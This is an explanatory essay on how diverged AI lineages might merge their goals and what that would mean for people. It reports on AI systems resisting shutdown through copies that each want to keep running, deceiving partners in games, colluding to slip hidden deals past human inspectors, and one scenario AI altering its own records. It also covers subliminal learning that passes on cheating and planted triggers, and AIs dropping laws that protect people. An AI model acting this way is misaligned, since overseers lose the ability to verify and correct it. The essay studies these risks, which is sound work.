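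The most detailed comparison comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models that differ in known ways, such as their initial random parameters or the order in which they saw their pretraining data. They counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a comparison group. The gain is the median rise in that probability among those students.

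| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The first row most closely resembles two lineages with a common ancestor, because its teacher and student are fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. Every other row also shows an effect, but a much weaker one.

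The pattern changed when Tang and colleagues trained students on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, instead of on the teacher's finished text. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with the same base had no consistent advantage. One model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them.

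Dubiński and colleagues passed on traits more worrying than animal preferences between models with the same base. They made a teacher cheat at chess by overwriting the state of the game, then trained students on the teacher's number lists and its probabilities for the next number. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. The student was trained only on numbers, but it answered in French for 23.5% of requests with women's names from the teacher's training, and for none with men's names.

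Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in its training, but in only 12.9% when they were blank. Tang and colleagues did find the effect in a small model when they trained all its parameters, so training all the parameters doesn't always prevent it, but the effect can't be relied on in any particular case.

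Ordinary cooperation could therefore change what the medical and ecology lineages want. Suppose the ecology lineage trains on thousands of virus reports that the medical lineage wrote. It might come to care a little more about medicine, even if the reports contain only measurements and neither lineage intended this effect. If both trained on each other's work, their goals might move closer together without any negotiation. If the influence were lopsided, one lineage might mostly absorb the other's preferences without agreeing to it.

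A joint successor would be especially exposed if the lineages built it from a copy of their common ancestor, because it would share a base with both and so learn most readily from either. Whichever lineage wrote more of the training data could tilt the successor's goals, and the experiment with French answers suggests that it might even plant a behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. The other lineage couldn't prevent this just by reading the data. It could compare the successor with the ancestor to look for unexpected changes, although that works best when the training has been narrow.

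The experiments are still a long way from showing this. Most of them used small models and simple preferences, and researchers had deliberately made the teachers' traits very strong. A real lineage's goals might be too complicated to pass on in this way, or might pass on too weakly to matter.

### Agents that can read each other's programs

Neither parameter merging nor subliminal learning involves a choice by the models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how AI agents behave when they do have choices by having language models play the kind of game Tennenholtz studied, in which the players' programs read each other's code.

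*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether models can understand programs that play games. Models read 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or meaningful class names, and still 84% of the time when all the remaining names were scrambled too. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

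That is impressive for programs nobody had designed to be easy to read, but two lineages would face a harder question. Each would want to know how the other's program will respond to its own, which may be much more complicated than a program that always cooperates. A 12% error rate would also be high for a deal the lineages could make only once.

Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs and play against each other. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, but they had different instructions:

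- Some had to get the highest score they could.
- Some had to do the same without deceiving or exploiting anyone.
- Some had to use deception wherever it would help.

Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each player could rewrite its program after seeing the other's last program and how it had played. They played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player earns a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points if the other player takes one.

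All three kinds of agent generally did best with cooperative partners. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the agents told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. The agents' programs examined the other side's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that copied the other side's last move.

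This is a little discouraging for the idea that readable programs will make deals binding. The agents could read each other's code, but they came to depend more on past behaviour, which players can observe without reading any code. In a merger, where the last move matters most and nobody can retaliate afterwards, a good record would be much less useful than a readable program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to model what would happen if successful kinds of agent became more common and unsuccessful ones died out. In the coin game, the agents that aimed only for a high score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Whether cooperation survives may therefore depend on the game and on which kind of agent is common at the start.

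The experiments resemble diverged lineages in one way, since copies of one model faced each other with different aims. But those aims came from a prompt, which is much easier to change than the results of months of training. The set-up also guaranteed that the program each agent showed was the one that played, and the agents never had to give up control of anything to keep a deal.

### A leader that several AIs trained together

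An experiment in 2026 came somewhat closer to building a joint successor. It took place in AI Village, a project in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and work on tasks together. The organizers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a model that would then lead them, as AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes.

The decisions were only partly collective. GPT-5.5 said the leader should be a manager who hands out tasks. Opus 4.7 proposed a very small model and wrote ten example situations with the right responses. Gemini suggested a larger model, but Opus ignored this and assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed with using the small one. Opus then told Kimi that they were close to a consensus, and Kimi agreed.

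After ten attempts, the agents had a small leader model that could send a message to the chat but do nothing else. On the third day, the organizers told them to use the most capable model they could fine-tune, which was Kimi K2.6. The agents prompted the existing Kimi to act like the leader they wanted, and trained the new leader on 22 of its answers. Kimi also picked out days from the project's history that showed good leadership, which supplied 25 more examples.

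The new leader was meant to be calm, concise and good at building consensus. It chose a dashboard of statistics about AI Village as the project and directed the other agents for 20 hours over five days, often writing in capital letters. The agents produced a working dashboard. They could have voted the leader out at any time, but they never did and praised it to the end.

Agents from rival developers followed a single AI that they had helped to design, without much argument. But there is little sign that they had anything to argue about, since they kept their own goals, had nothing to lose if the leader turned out badly, and could remove it. The only real disagreement, over which model to use, ended when one agent ignored another and the organizers then stepped in. None of the agents objected that the new leader was a descendant of one of the parties, though two rival lineages would probably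 consider that a serious problem.

A single run also can't show why any of this happened. The agents had instructions never to pause, which may explain why they didn't stop to judge their leader. AI Village noticed that the leader was confused about its identity at first, but Kimi had shown milder signs of the same problem before any training. Nobody compared the trained leader with a Kimi that was only given the 22 examples as instructions, so the training may have contributed very little. The agents' modest ambitions for their leader may have come from dozens of hours of earlier work together, but AI Village says this is hard to know from one run.

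## Would a merger make the diverged population one again?

If the medical and ecology lineages settle the weights, build a joint successor, check it and hand over their machines, the data centre will run perhaps a thousand copies of one AI, as it did before the lineages drifted apart. Whether the population is one again depends on what "one" means, and there are at least three reasonable answers.

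The copies could have the *same goal*, so that they all want the same state of the world. They could follow the *same plan*, so that each copy's actions fit with the others'. Or they could form a *common front*, so that an outsider can't make a deal with some of them against the rest.

A group can have one of these without the others. Two surgeons who both want to save a patient can still reach for the same instrument at the same time. A buyer and a seller with opposed interests follow one plan when they keep to a delivery schedule. *The Pando Problem* points out that European colonizers often acted without coordinating or consciously sharing goals, yet had a powerful and coherent effect on the societies they colonized. To outsiders they could look like a common front, although many were rivals.

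A goal merger is meant to give the lineages the same goal. They will share a plan or present a united front only as far as having that goal in common leads them to.

### Same goal, different plans

When Dai returned to mergers in a 2019 discussion, he quoted the economist Robin Hanson's remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai found this puzzling, because most real-world coordination costs seemed to him to come from differences in values. Another participant sided with Hanson and said that cooperation usually has other requirements too, such as the parties knowing that their values match, knowing that the others are willing to cooperate, and understanding what they would gain.

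Even a shared goal may not be enough to make the population act as one. Suppose two copies of the successor lose contact for an hour during an outbreak. Their goal gives 10 if one simulates the virus while the other collects data, and 0 if both do the same job. If each picks a job at random, they end up with different jobs half the time, for an average of 5. Both good arrangements score the same, so their goal doesn't determine who should do what. They need a convention, for instance that the copy with the lower serial number runs the simulation.

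Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested language models on problems of this kind in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. They share a reward of 10 points if Bob guesses right and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. They haven't agreed what the light means, so it is no use to them, and the best choice is to remove the wall for a certain 10 − 5 = 5 points.

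Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each had concluded that its own reading was the natural one.

*The Pando Problem* gives a reason to expect copies of one model to do better. It argues that AIs with similar training could coordinate without communicating, because each can treat its own likely choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light in the same way, so it could coordinate with itself. But models performed worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. It behaved as if a copy would share its idea of the natural signal, even though it had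 no consistent idea of one.

More capable models aren't reliably better at this. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Separate training could also break a convention that copies once shared. Many of the programs models wrote for this game relied on alphabetical order, which can change with the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Two lineages that both sort jobs by urgency might likewise produce different lists after a few years in different fields.

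Other tests are more encouraging. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, studied more than 20 models in games where players can't communicate and do well by picking the choice that stands out. The models often matched or outperformed people, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or cultural nuance.

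Copies of a joint successor could also talk to each other most of the time, which should help them cooperate but might not be enough. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of one model free communication and told them all to maximize the group's revenue. Each copy had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others, and a copy kept any piece it sent. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked and always shared, while copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many. When the experimenters' software answered every request automatically, o3's figure rose to 95%, so its copies could do the work but often didn't help each other.

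Models with this problem did better when given small bonuses for sharing. An agent that cared only about the group's revenue wouldn't need a bonus, so perhaps the copies had never adopted the goal in their instructions. That makes the experiment better evidence that a common goal is hard to instil than that AIs with a common goal coordinate badly. Both models also date from 2025.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents found it easier to finish a job another agent had started, within a certain time, than to act together at the same moment. The simultaneous tasks also required agents to find their way to the right positions, so poor coordination wasn't the only difficulty.

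Two lineages could deal with much of this by writing conventions into the merger. Hayler and colleagues gave agents the same short instruction to avoid any signal that an equally good one could replace. In the cat and dog game, the agents then consistently removed the wall. When two copies of the same model played nine games, the instruction reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

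### "My lineage survives"

Two lineages can have goals with the same wording and still be rivals, for instance if both have the goal "my lineage survives" and the data centre has room for only one. Their utility functions differ because "my" refers to the medical lineage in one and the ecology lineage in the other.

A merger can solve this by replacing "my survival" with the survival of named lineages. If the successor puts half its weight on the medical lineage's survival and half on the ecology lineage's, all its copies can share that single goal. The parents would still have to decide what counts as survival. If it means that the present copies keep running, the deal must reserve some machines for them, because handing every machine to the successor would end both lineages. If it is enough for a successor to go on caring about medicine and habitats, the parents lose nothing by merging.

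The successor's own copies can also end up with conflicting goals. Suppose its training leaves it with a wish to keep running, alongside the agreed goal. If there are a thousand copies, each will want itself to keep running. When the developer has to shut down 100 of them, each will want to be among the 900 that remain. They wouldn't have this conflict if each wanted 900 copies to keep running and didn't mind which.

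### From many AIs to one

In 2008, Dai imagined a society of AIs and expected all of them to merge into a *singleton*, a single top-level decision-making agency that no rival could challenge. It would maximize a weighted average of all the original AIs' utility functions.

Dai had one doubt, about minds that rewrite their own goals and rely on a trusted third party to check the change. While there are ten of them, any two can ask one of the other eight. But Dai asked who would act as the third party once only two merged groups, which he called "borgs" after Star Trek, were left. The process might stop there. This doubt doesn't apply to AIs that build a joint successor, because they can watch the construction themselves.

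The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar idea by a different argument in a December 2025 talk. He argued that empires stop growing because rulers have to rely on other people. A pharaoh has to send a general, who may decide to become pharaoh himself, but an AI can send a copy of itself. Joining a merged "super-mind" might then become better than staying outside, and he thought nobody would get out of a singleton once it existed. He wasn't sure things would go that far. Minds might instead behave like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse.

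Millidge also expected a super-mind's values to appeal at least somewhat to all its members, because a mind that doesn't care about paperclips won't join one that does. This expectation is reassuring only if minds can safely refuse to join.

### Three equal lineages

Suppose the data centre also houses an energy lineage, trained to run power grids. The three lineages are equally strong, and any two together can take all of the third's machines without damaging anything.

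For any division, some pair can do better by itself, as with the three programs that had to divide a prize by majority vote. To see why, call the shares a, b and c. A pair has a reason to break away unless it already holds everything, so a stable division would need a + b, b + c and a + c all to be at least 1. Adding these conditions gives 2(a + b + c) of at least 3, but the shares add up to 1, so 2(a + b + c) is only 2. Game theorists use the term *core* for the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself, and here the core is empty.

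The bargaining could still end. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu, 1992) analysed a procedure in which one player proposes a group and a division of the gains, and any member who rejects the proposal can make the next one. It looked for outcomes that survive even if players can change their strategies together. When the core is empty, only two players make a deal. In this example, two lineages would take half each and leave the third with nothing. If either demanded more than half, it would lose its partner to the third.

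Any of the three pairs could form. The same starting goals and strengths might therefore lead to a successor that cares about medicine and habitats, medicine and power grids, or habitats and power grids. Dai's singleton would maximize a weighted average of all the original goals, but one of the weights could be zero. Each lineage has a strong reason to join the first merger, even if there is little time for checks. If a pair spends a year examining its successor, the excluded lineage has that year to break up the deal.

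The danger is smaller if driving out the third lineage would destroy enough of the prize. When each lineage has a third, any two hold two-thirds, so they gain by breaking away only if more than two-thirds would be left afterwards. If the attack would destroy over a third of the prize, the equal division is stable, and Moldovanu found that all three players then make a deal together, except possibly where someone is indifferent. For related lineages, the equal division is stable at a lower level of damage. If each values the others' use of a resource at 0.2 times its own, as the medical and ecology lineages roughly do, the attack would have to destroy only about 22% of the prize.

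If the attack would destroy only a fifth of the prize and the lineages don't care about each other's goals, two of them merge and take 0.4 each. All three would prefer shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, but the excluded lineage could break that deal by offering one of the others 0.5. Rational bargaining between three lineages can therefore waste part of the prize even when nobody is hiding anything.

An indispensable lineage makes the outcome more stable, but not fairer. *The Core*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham for a game theory course, gives an example of parties voting on how to divide $100 million. Under the original rules, no division is stable. If the rules change to require an 80% majority, every winning group needs both party A and party B, and any split of the full sum between them is stable. Similarly, if the energy lineage controlled the power supply and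 no pair could win without it, the only stable division would give it everything, because the other two would compete to be its partner.

Stable divisions remain uncommon when agents differ in strength. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) models power struggles without fixed rules, in which some agents add more than others to a group's power. In the model with three agents, at most six of the infinitely many possible divisions are stable.

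### Drift after the merger

Even if all the lineages end up in a single successor, the hospitals will still need a medical assistant and the conservation agency will still need an ecologist. If rival companies offer specialized systems, the developer will probably copy the successor and train the copies for different jobs, and their goals can drift apart again.

Millidge compares one form of divergence to cancer. A super-mind depends on its members cooperating, but some might begin to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. He also expects the rate of divergence to limit how large an AI with coherent values could become. Signals take years to reach even Alpha Centauri, so an AI that expanded there would have to let its successors act alone for long periods. If it expected a distant probe's values to drift too far, it would have no reason to send one.

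For a population in one data centre, the natural remedy is to merge again. A simple model can illustrate how often, though it isn't based on measurements. Suppose each merger costs K units of computing time. After t years of drift, the copies waste d × t units a year by working against each other. Over T years this waste adds up to dT²/2, so the average yearly cost, including the merger, is

K/T + dT/2

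Merging more often limits drift but uses more resources. The combined burden of merging and drift is lowest when the two parts are equal, at an interval of T = √(2K/d) years. If K = 8 and d = 1, the best interval is √16 = 4 years.

| Years between mergers | Yearly cost of merging | Yearly cost of drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If better technology cuts the cost of a merger to a quarter, the best interval between mergers falls to 2 years, but the total yearly cost only halves. As long as mergers cost anything, the best policy is to let the copies drift between them, so most of the time they are only approximately one population.

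In the model, a merger takes the same resources however far the copies have drifted. If it also took an extra amount proportional to the time since the last merger, the best interval wouldn't change, because every schedule would use the same extra resources per year. But lineages that merge by averaging their parameters would have to do so before they drift too far apart for averaging to work.

### Which goals should the next merger honour?

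The terms of future mergers affect how lineages behave in the meantime. Suppose the successor wants 50 of every 100 computing hours to go to medicine and 50 to ecology. The developer makes two lineages from it. Four years later, one wants 80 hours for medicine, while the other still wants 50. If they merge again by averaging their goals, medicine gets 65 hours. The lineage that drifted has moved the whole population's goal 15 hours toward its own, to the disadvantage of the lineage that kept the original goal.

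It could gain even more by exaggerating. If it trains the copies that will represent it in the merger to want all 100 hours for medicine, the average rises to 75, which is closer to the 80 it wants. The other lineage can respond by training its representatives to want none, which returns the average to the original 50, a division that none of the representatives wants.

The copies could avoid this contest by agreeing, before they separate, that any later merger will restore the original goal. They still all want the same thing before the split, so they have no weights to bargain over, and any later drift is a loss by the standard of their shared goal. The agreement also removes the reward for drifting, because medicine will get 50 hours whatever either lineage comes to want.

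Returning to an old goal may also be technically easier than negotiating a new one. The developer could store the successor's parameters and train each new generation from them. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, this usually kept traits from growing.

When it is time to return to the stored original, a lineage that now wants 80 hours for medicine would prefer the 65 it could get from a fresh bargain to the 50 it agreed to. So the agreement has to bind the lineages from the start. They could entrust the stored original, and control of enough machines to enforce its return, to someone whose goals don't drift along with theirs. They could also set an early date for the return, when breaking the agreement would still gain them little.

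A strict return would also erase useful changes. If the medical lineage had learned that a promising treatment doesn't work, its successor would forget that. The copies could agree to keep what they have learned and drop their new preferences, but neural networks don't store knowledge and preferences in separate places. The lineages might also disagree about what the original goal was. After years in hospitals, one might take "human welfare" to mean mainly long life and sincerely believe it always meant that. The stored original could settle some of these disputes, though it would have to judge situations it had never encountered. If the original weights came from threats, or from a merger that shut somebody out, returning to them would preserve that unfairness.

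### Merged, never diverged or held together by a treaty

A developer could also prevent most of the divergence, or the lineages could keep their separate goals under an enforced treaty.

| Population | Same goal | Same plan | Common front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never diverged | Yes, unless the goal refers to the copy that has it | If the copies have good conventions | Likely while they share a goal |
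| Merged | Until drift resumes | If the merger includes good conventions | Likely until drift resumes |
| Held together by a treaty | No | Where the treaty sets one | If the treaty prevents separate deals with outsiders |

Right after a merger, the population is much like one that never diverged, but its goals may be quite different from the ancestor's. The balance between medicine and habitats now depends on how strong each lineage was, what it could threaten, and perhaps which lineages merged first. If someone restarted the ancestor, it might reject the result.

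A treaty gives an outsider more opportunity to turn the lineages against each other than a merger into a single successor does. If the ecology lineage is unhappy with its share, someone could promise it a larger one in return for help against the medical lineage. An AI built to enforce the treaty might prevent such a deal, but the ecology lineage would still have a motive to accept one. If the single successor has no self-referring goals, an outsider can't make this kind of offer until its copies drift apart.

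But a treaty handles drift better than a merger does, because it can divide machines without specifying the lineages' goals. If the ecology lineage's interest shifts from wetlands to coral reefs, it keeps the same machines, and nobody has to negotiate a new goal. In the illustration above, the population loses 4 units a year to drift and repeated mergers. If it would lose only 3 by enforcing a treaty and missing some good trades, the lineages would do better to stay separate. Preventing divergence would be better still if the copies lost less than 3 units a year by not specializing.

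## What would such mergers mean for people?

As long as a developer controls the data centre, the medical and ecology lineages can merge only with its permission. If AIs became too powerful for any owner to stop, people would need some other protection, which might be the law.

### Would AIs keep a law that protects people?

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. If you had to move abroad, you would want a place that valued your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You wouldn't look for a country full of short, stupid and sickly people, or choose one by studying surveys of its inhabitants' values. As long as robots aren't vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be able, peaceful and willing to settle disputes under a law that both sides accept. He argues that what robots want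 hardly matters if they get it mainly through trade.

Once AIs are far more capable than people, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire in. People would have little to sell and would live on what they owned, so they would mostly need AIs to respect property. Hanson hopes that the law that keeps the peace among AIs will also keep the peace between AIs and people. An AI that helped seize a pensioner's savings would then weaken a rule that protects its own property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to keep old loyalties.

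In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) replies that AIs that merge their utility functions won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Property law would then protect only people, and the merged AI could drop it without risking anything of its own. If AIs can probably merge, Dai thinks trying to preserve today's legal institutions for their sake is probably futile. He adds that even a comfortable retirement for humanity would probably waste most of what the universe could offer.

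Dai's reply is strongest if the merger is complete and lasting. If merging is difficult enough that copies drift apart between mergers, they will still need rules in the meantime, but those rules needn't cover people. In a forum discussion of Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, Kokotajlo points out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world between them. A Native American prophet who expected the Europeans' laws to protect his tribe too would have been disastrously wrong. So Hanson's argument works only if AIs have a law among themselves that they can't easily apply without including people.

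Hanson answers that AIs will start out inside human society, each serving particular people. Kokotajlo doubts that this helps for long. He imagines an island, Atlantis, that hires European servants and craftsmen from 1500 but forbids its own people to learn European languages or ideas. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in control.

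Some recent work proposes giving AIs a reason to keep the peace. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, the legal scholar argues that treating very capable AIs as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely. He suggests that giving them a small set of rights under private law, which covers matters such as contracts and property, might make it less likely. These rights might also make mergers less attractive, because AIs that can rely on contracts have less to gain from merging.

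Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence would stop short of taking everything, under surprisingly weak conditions. The paper draws on three ideas from economics, and a merger would affect each of them differently:

- **Competition between jurisdictions.** A ruler can't take too much from people who can move to a rival's territory. If the rivals merge, people have nowhere else to go.
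- **An all-encompassing interest.** A ruler who takes a share of everything gains by leaving people enough to keep producing. A merger could strengthen this restraint, because two rival AIs might each strip people of their property before the other could.
- **Trading on credit.** Someone who is owed goods next year wants the debtor alive and working. This could survive a merger.

But shares and debts are worth protecting only while people produce something the AI wants. They offer much less protection in Hanson's retirement period, when people have little to sell.

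Another approach is to build respect for the law into the AI, as Boeglin (2026) proposes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, which calls for "law-first" alignment. One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers who could make an AI value obedience to the law wouldn't give it other good values too. One answer is that it is far easier to check whether a company followed a rule than whether it has good values, and the same may be true of AIs.

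A merger could still undo this protection. Suppose the medical lineage gives 10 to any outcome in which nobody breaks the law and 0 to any other. The ecology lineage gives 15 to an illegal project and 3 to the best legal one. With equal weights, the joint successor scores the illegal project at (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 15) = 7.5 and the legal one at (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 3) = 6.5, so it breaks the law. In the weighted sum, obeying the law is only a preference, which the successor will give up for a large enough benefit. To prevent this, the medical lineage would have to make obedience to the law a fixed condition of the merger.

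### Can an AI that accepts correction merge?

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. In the 2019 post, Dai also thinks that if this applies to the AI's successors too, the AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

Suppose the medical lineage accepts correction from the hospitals, while the ecology lineage accepts it from nobody. If their successor can't be corrected, the medical lineage has helped build something the hospitals can't stop, which a corrigible AI shouldn't do. If the hospitals can correct the successor, the ecology lineage has handed its machines to an AI whose goal the hospitals could rewrite the next day.

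The ecology lineage might still agree if it were offered a large enough share. Suppose it expects 0.3 of a pool of computing time from a war and would normally get 0.4 in a deal. Let q be the probability that the hospitals rewrite the successor to serve only medicine. The ecology lineage then expects (1 − q) × 0.4 from the deal, which is more than it expects from a war only if q is below 25%. If q is 50%, a promised share of 0.8 would bring its expectation back to 0.4. If q is above 70%, not even the whole pool would be enough. So a corrigible lineage may still be able to merge, but it has to give up bargaining weight to do so. The hospitals also can't easily reassure the ecology lineage that q is low, since they can change their minds and have no code to show it.

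Dai worries mainly that if merging is a big advantage and corrigible AIs can't do it, they may be outcompeted by AIs that can. Any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must therefore also preserve its ability to coordinate. How serious this problem is depends on how much more AIs gain by merging than by trading, because a corrigible AI can still make contracts. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the aligned AI, Elara-3, has a more ordinary disadvantage. It has to ask permission for important decisions and won't consider some options at all, while the misaligned Agent-4 helps criminals so that governments will need its help against them.

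After reporting the whole discussion to the White House, Elara-3 nevertheless makes a deal with two AIs that don't truly answer to people. It can do so because all three sign a treaty and keep their separate goals. But this only moves Dai's problem to Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the treaty, because the other two AIs would have no reason to trust an enforcer that the White House could rewrite.

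Lineages with a single developer may avoid the problem, because their successor can answer to the same people they do. If the hospitals and the conservation agency each had the right to correct their own lineage, they would need a new rule for the successor. They might agree that both must approve any change to its goal but that either can shut it down. Each could then threaten a shutdown to get its way.

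### Could people take part in the deal?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

In the earlier example of three equal lineages, any two could merge and shut out the third. If the three parties were two AIs and humanity, people would belong to two of the three possible pairs. But each member of a pair has to rely on the other's promises, so if only the AIs can verify each other's commitments, the pair that leaves out humanity is the easiest to form. Kokotajlo adds that people will become less useful as allies as AIs grow stronger, and that an AI may find it easier to win human support with lies than with an honest offer.

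People might instead try to benefit from the AIs' rivalry, but this may not work. A reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares it to the leader of a developing country trying to play two industrial powers off against each other. The powers are rivals, but they communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they see through the scheme.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to plans in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose an AI that secretly wants staples designs tiny machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the designs. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the designs, without knowing what the inspector wants. Or it could hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, written so that the inspector can see it will divide the universe between the two AIs. The human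 overseers would then approve the design without being able to read the deal.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can prevent this. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems "can readily be avoided". He asks which conditions would make colluding a losing strategy for even the most selfish AI.

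Suppose several AI systems check the same answer, and any one of them can expose a lie. If each independently stays silent with probability 0.9, the lie stays hidden 81% of the time with two systems, but only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time with 20. A large group of checkers is much safer than a pair if their choices are independent. Twenty copies of one lineage might all stay silent for the same reason, which would leave the chance that the lie stays hidden close to 90%. People may therefore want AIs that check each other to come from lineages that have drifted apart, and may not want those lineages to merge.

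In an online debate with Drexler, Yudkowsky objected that if 20 entities much smarter than us would all gain by cooperating, it is hubris to think we can stop them. Drexler answered that ruling out promising approaches calls for something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he accepted that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating. But he asked what those AIs could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that limited systems could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, so people could use them to build strong defences first. By then they disagreed more about how much people could achieve with AIs too limited to collude than about collusion itself.

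Even without collusion, people may not know which AI to believe. In the 2026 scenario, the US government isolates copies of Elara-3 and Agent-4 and has them examine each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts can't tell which AI is right, but the president eventually decides that Agent-4 is too likely to be misaligned to keep running.

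### Would people see it coming?

Hanson finds it implausible that AIs would all naturally merge into one system. Other sceptics point out that reading a neural network's parameters is currently a bit like looking at someone's brain scan to decide whether to trust them. AIs with similar training may resemble one another, but people also resemble one another and still find it hard to cooperate.

In the debate that followed Dai's 2019 post, one critic expected AIs to cooperate better than people but to improve gradually, much as human cooperation has improved over the centuries. The critic later argued that some AIs would cooperate better than others, and that people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. Dai replied that AI designers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did, and would probably look for minds that coordinate well because coordination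 is a big competitive advantage.

A gradual improvement in AIs' ability to coordinate would be safer than a sudden one, but only if people can see it happening and are willing to stop it. AIs that expected people to intervene would have a reason to hide how well they could coordinate. Companies might also be reluctant to give up coordination that improved their products.

Kokotajlo thinks human-level coordination would probably be enough for AIs to carry out a coup once they had a good chance of success. So evidence that AIs are bad at merging is only weak evidence that people are safe from them.

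### What would people's share be?

People's prospects are better if one of the parties to the deal shares their values. In the ending of AI Futures' *AI 2027* where Consensus-1 is a true goal merger, the American parent is Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. People have no say in the merged goal. If neither parent values people for their own sake, no choice of bargaining weights can make their successor do so.

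In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 is mostly aligned with the people it serves. Under the three-way deal, it will manage its quarter of space for the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs care little about Earth, so they give up little by leaving it to people. The scenario's main author says he had Elara-3 turn out well partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

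A fixed share like this protects people better than a bargaining weight might. As with the uniform ore, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum can give the side with the lower weight nothing, unless that side has diminishing returns. Suppose people have a weight of 0.1 and a utility of ln x, where x is their share, and the paperclip side has a weight of 0.9 and a utility of 1 − x. The successor maximizes 0.1 ln x + 0.9(1 − x), which gives people x = 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

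Most people could probably get most of what they want from a tiny part of the universe, so it seems realistic to assume diminishing returns for them. But their representative would be unwise to rely on that assumption when it could ask for a guaranteed share.

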